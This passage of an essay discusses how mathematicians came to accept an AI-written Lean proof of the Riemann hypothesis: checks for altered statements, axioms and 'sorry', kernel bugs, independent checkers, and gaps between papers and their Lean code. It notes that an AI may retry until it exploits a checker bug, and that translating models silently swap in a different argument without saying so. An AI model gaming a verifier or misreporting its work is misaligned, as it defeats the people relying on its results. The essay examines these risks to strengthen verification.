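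Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement. For every complex number *s*, it says, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. (Mathlib mentions 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.)

A reader also needs to know that Mathlib's ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, define that function as the unique one that equals the sum wherever the real part of *s* is above 1 and is holomorphic (has a complex derivative) everywhere except at 1. Mathlib contains proofs that its ζ has both properties, so it is the same function.

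Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

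**Does the code compile?** Code compiles if Lean processes every file without an error, which rules out a proof that looks complete but contains steps Lean would reject. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, and all got the same exported proof.

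Code can compile in Lean without proving the Riemann hypothesis, so someone has to check that it proves the intended statement and assumes nothing extra. Its author could redefine "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 = 1, or declare the hypothesis an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will still compile the file, with a warning.

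To rule out a changed definition, members of the community wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked for extra assumptions by listing every axiom on which the results depend. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he found only the three that are standard in Lean.

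The last check is whether independent checkers agree, which guards against a fault in the kernel itself. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, because of a bug. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that this was an out-of-date version of nanoda with an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed.

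In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on proof assistants, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. He compares using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, so independent checking still helps if people keep their checkers up to date.

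By November, Lean's developers had built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still contain bugs, so the developers also produced con-ron, a version in another programming language. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people all accepted the Riemann proof. The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, so a malicious program hidden in the original files could not interfere with them.

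### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

These checks give a mathematician good reason to accept the result even if she thinks Claude is usually wrong. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 announced proofs of famous conjectures is right. A hurried referee who accepts every right proof and 1 in 20 wrong ones offers little reassurance, because a proof he accepts has only a 2 per cent chance of being right:

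0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.02.

If a set of checks accepts every right proof and only one wrong proof in a million, the figure is 99.9 per cent:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001) = 0.999.

If the source is ten times less reliable, and so right only once in 10,000 attempts, a proof that passes the check still has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. The source's reliability hardly matters once the check is strict enough. By contrast, the main reason to accept a hurricane forecast is the source's track record.

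The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and it assumes that wrong proofs get through by accident. An AI system that keeps trying until a checker accepts its work might find a bug that nobody would hit by chance. So a checker's long record on human proofs is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. Using several checkers written by different people gives better protection, because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each one.

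Claude itself wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under close human supervision, and Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If these had been the only checks, mathematicians would have been relying partly on the system whose work they were examining. But other people ran the official kernel and nanoda on the proof, and neither program depends on con-leche. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone can repeat his checks.

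Most people who accept the result have not run any of these programs. They rely on the testimony of people who have. That testimony is unusually good because it comes from experts who put their names to it, work at different institutions and would quickly be contradicted if the code failed on someone else's computer.

### Tymoczko's objection

Philosophers argued about computer proofs long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to more than 1,400 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them, which took over a thousand hours and was more work than any mathematician could verify by hand.

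Thomas Tymoczko objected to Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He thought a proof should be convincing, open to formalization and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it from beginning to end. Nobody could survey this one. Mathematicians believed the computer's part because they believed the computer worked, which is a claim about a physical machine. Tymoczko argued that if the theorem counts as proved, mathematics now contains results that people know partly by experiment, and the idea of a proof has changed.

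Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs they can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being surveyable helps people check whether they have a proof but is not part of what makes something a proof, and that a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that relying on experience was not new, because mathematicians had always used long calculations and trusted whoever or whatever performed them. The proof has since become more secure. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had produced a formal version, and a proof assistant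 had checked both the reasoning and the computer's part.

The Riemann proof is a harder case than Tymoczko's, because mathematicians could at least read Appel and Haken's overall argument. But it is also less like the story of Simon. The Martians had only Simon's word for his later results, whereas Claude supplied every step, and programs it did not control checked them. If anything now has to be trusted as Simon was, it is the checkers, and people can inspect their code, compare them with one another and prove things about them.

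Tymoczko was right that the grounds for accepting such a proof are partly empirical, but they aren't necessarily weaker than the grounds for accepting a proof on paper, since a human reader can lose concentration or miss a gap. Torres describes an example from the same day. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Another expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. That evening mathematicians had better reason to accept the AI proof than Masullo's, even though his was the only one they could read.

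### What mathematicians still want

On the day of the release, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. The first, about the flow of an ideal fluid, had a proof that people could read. The second, about fluids with friction, had a technically readable paper and a broadly clear strategy, but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

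People can use some results without understanding why they are true. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Many theorems that assumed this hypothesis no longer need the assumption. One of them is about a test for whether a large number is prime, based on Gary Miller's work in the 1970s. The test runs a short calculation with each whole number up to a limit, which is about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. If the hypothesis is true, a number that passes every time must be prime. A programmer who uses the test needs to know only that the hypothesis is true.

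A number theorist usually wants more than a checked proof, because she hopes to use the ideas elsewhere. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, describes the view, now common among mathematicians, that proofs earned credit because they indicated that someone had understood something, and that they lose this value when a machine can produce them without anyone understanding them. Sanderson wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations" as they do for new proofs.

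Tao made a related proposal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026. According to McBurnett, he urged his colleagues to care less about who proves a result first and more about exposition, refereeing and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

Work on the Riemann proof began immediately. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which depends on 13 further claims, none of which it fully proves. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof that passed all the checks with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original length. The shorter proof makes the result only slightly more certain,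 since it rewrites the same argument, but people are much more likely to learn something from it.

### A theorem without its written argument

When a written proof and a Lean proof appear together, readers may assume that Lean has confirmed the written one. According to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The company released a paper and Lean code that it described as formalizing the paper's results.

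Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct. Their objection is that the Lean proof differs from the proof in the paper, and so cannot confirm it. They begin with a simple example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1,

and suppose a student wants to show that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. He writes that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. His claim about *p* is true, but his argument is wrong twice over. At *x* = 0 his formula gives −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. The correct formula is

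*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1),

in which neither factor can be negative in that range.

Bastounis and colleagues asked a version of GPT-6 to translate the faulty argument into Lean. The model instead returned a proof based on the correct formula, and Lean accepted it. A student who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that his own argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes material. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound on a function's derivatives up to order *m* that uses derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument. The researchers say the code does not show that the paper is right, but they do not say the paper is wrong.

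They expect such differences because of how people use these systems. An AI model that has to turn a written proof into Lean code revises the code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument has a gap, the model can succeed only by finding another argument, and nothing in the procedure requires it to report the change. Asking a model to translate the code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

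The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in her own work. She has excellent reason to accept the theorem, but the Lean code gives her no reason to accept the paper's stronger version of the lemma. She would need to check the paper's argument for it or use the weaker version proved in the code.

However, a mismatch is not evidence of an error. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers behind it. He found that some intermediate results covered narrower cases or used different definitions, but none of the differences he investigated was a mistake in the papers or the code. Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof, but it will return as people write explanations, because Lean checks only the code.

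### How far this kind of checking extends

Mathematicians did not have to assume Claude was accurate. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Panigrahy and Sharan, shows one drawback of making that assumption. They call a system trusted if people assume it is accurate, and prove that an accurate, trusted system cannot match human reasoners on every task. Their proof builds on work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, and a simple version goes like this.

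Suppose a system can examine any computer program and reply "it stops", "it runs forever" or "I don't know". Someone writes a program, *G*, that queries the system about *G* itself. *G* runs forever if the reply is "it stops", and stops if it gets either of the other replies.

An accurate system can't answer that *G* stops, because *G* would then run forever, or that *G* runs forever, because *G* would then stop. It has to answer "I don't know", and so *G* stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can work out in a minute that *G* stops, even though the system can't give that answer.

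The result depends on a program designed to defeat the system, and on a definition of accuracy that a single false answer would violate. A system could fail on *G* and still be extremely useful. The result also doesn't undermine the Riemann proof, since nobody accepted that proof on the assumption that Claude makes no mistakes. Proof checkers have a related limit. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof that con-leche is safe has to assume that set theory is consistent.

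Proof checking is also limited in practice because most AI outputs have no formal statement to check. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises of a cancer diagnosis are observations of a patient, and a proof checker cannot determine whether the photograph was clear or the laboratory mixed up two samples. People may not even agree on what would make moral advice correct.

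Software is a more promising case, because people can sometimes say exactly what a program should do, though they can easily leave something out. Suppose a customer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists, and requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof checker would confirm that it does. The customer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

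Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but nobody could write a complete list of requirements for a program that decides which patients to send home. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s might have required a model to predict deaths accurately on hospital records. A formal proof that it did so would have been valid, but the model would still have rated asthma patients as low risk.
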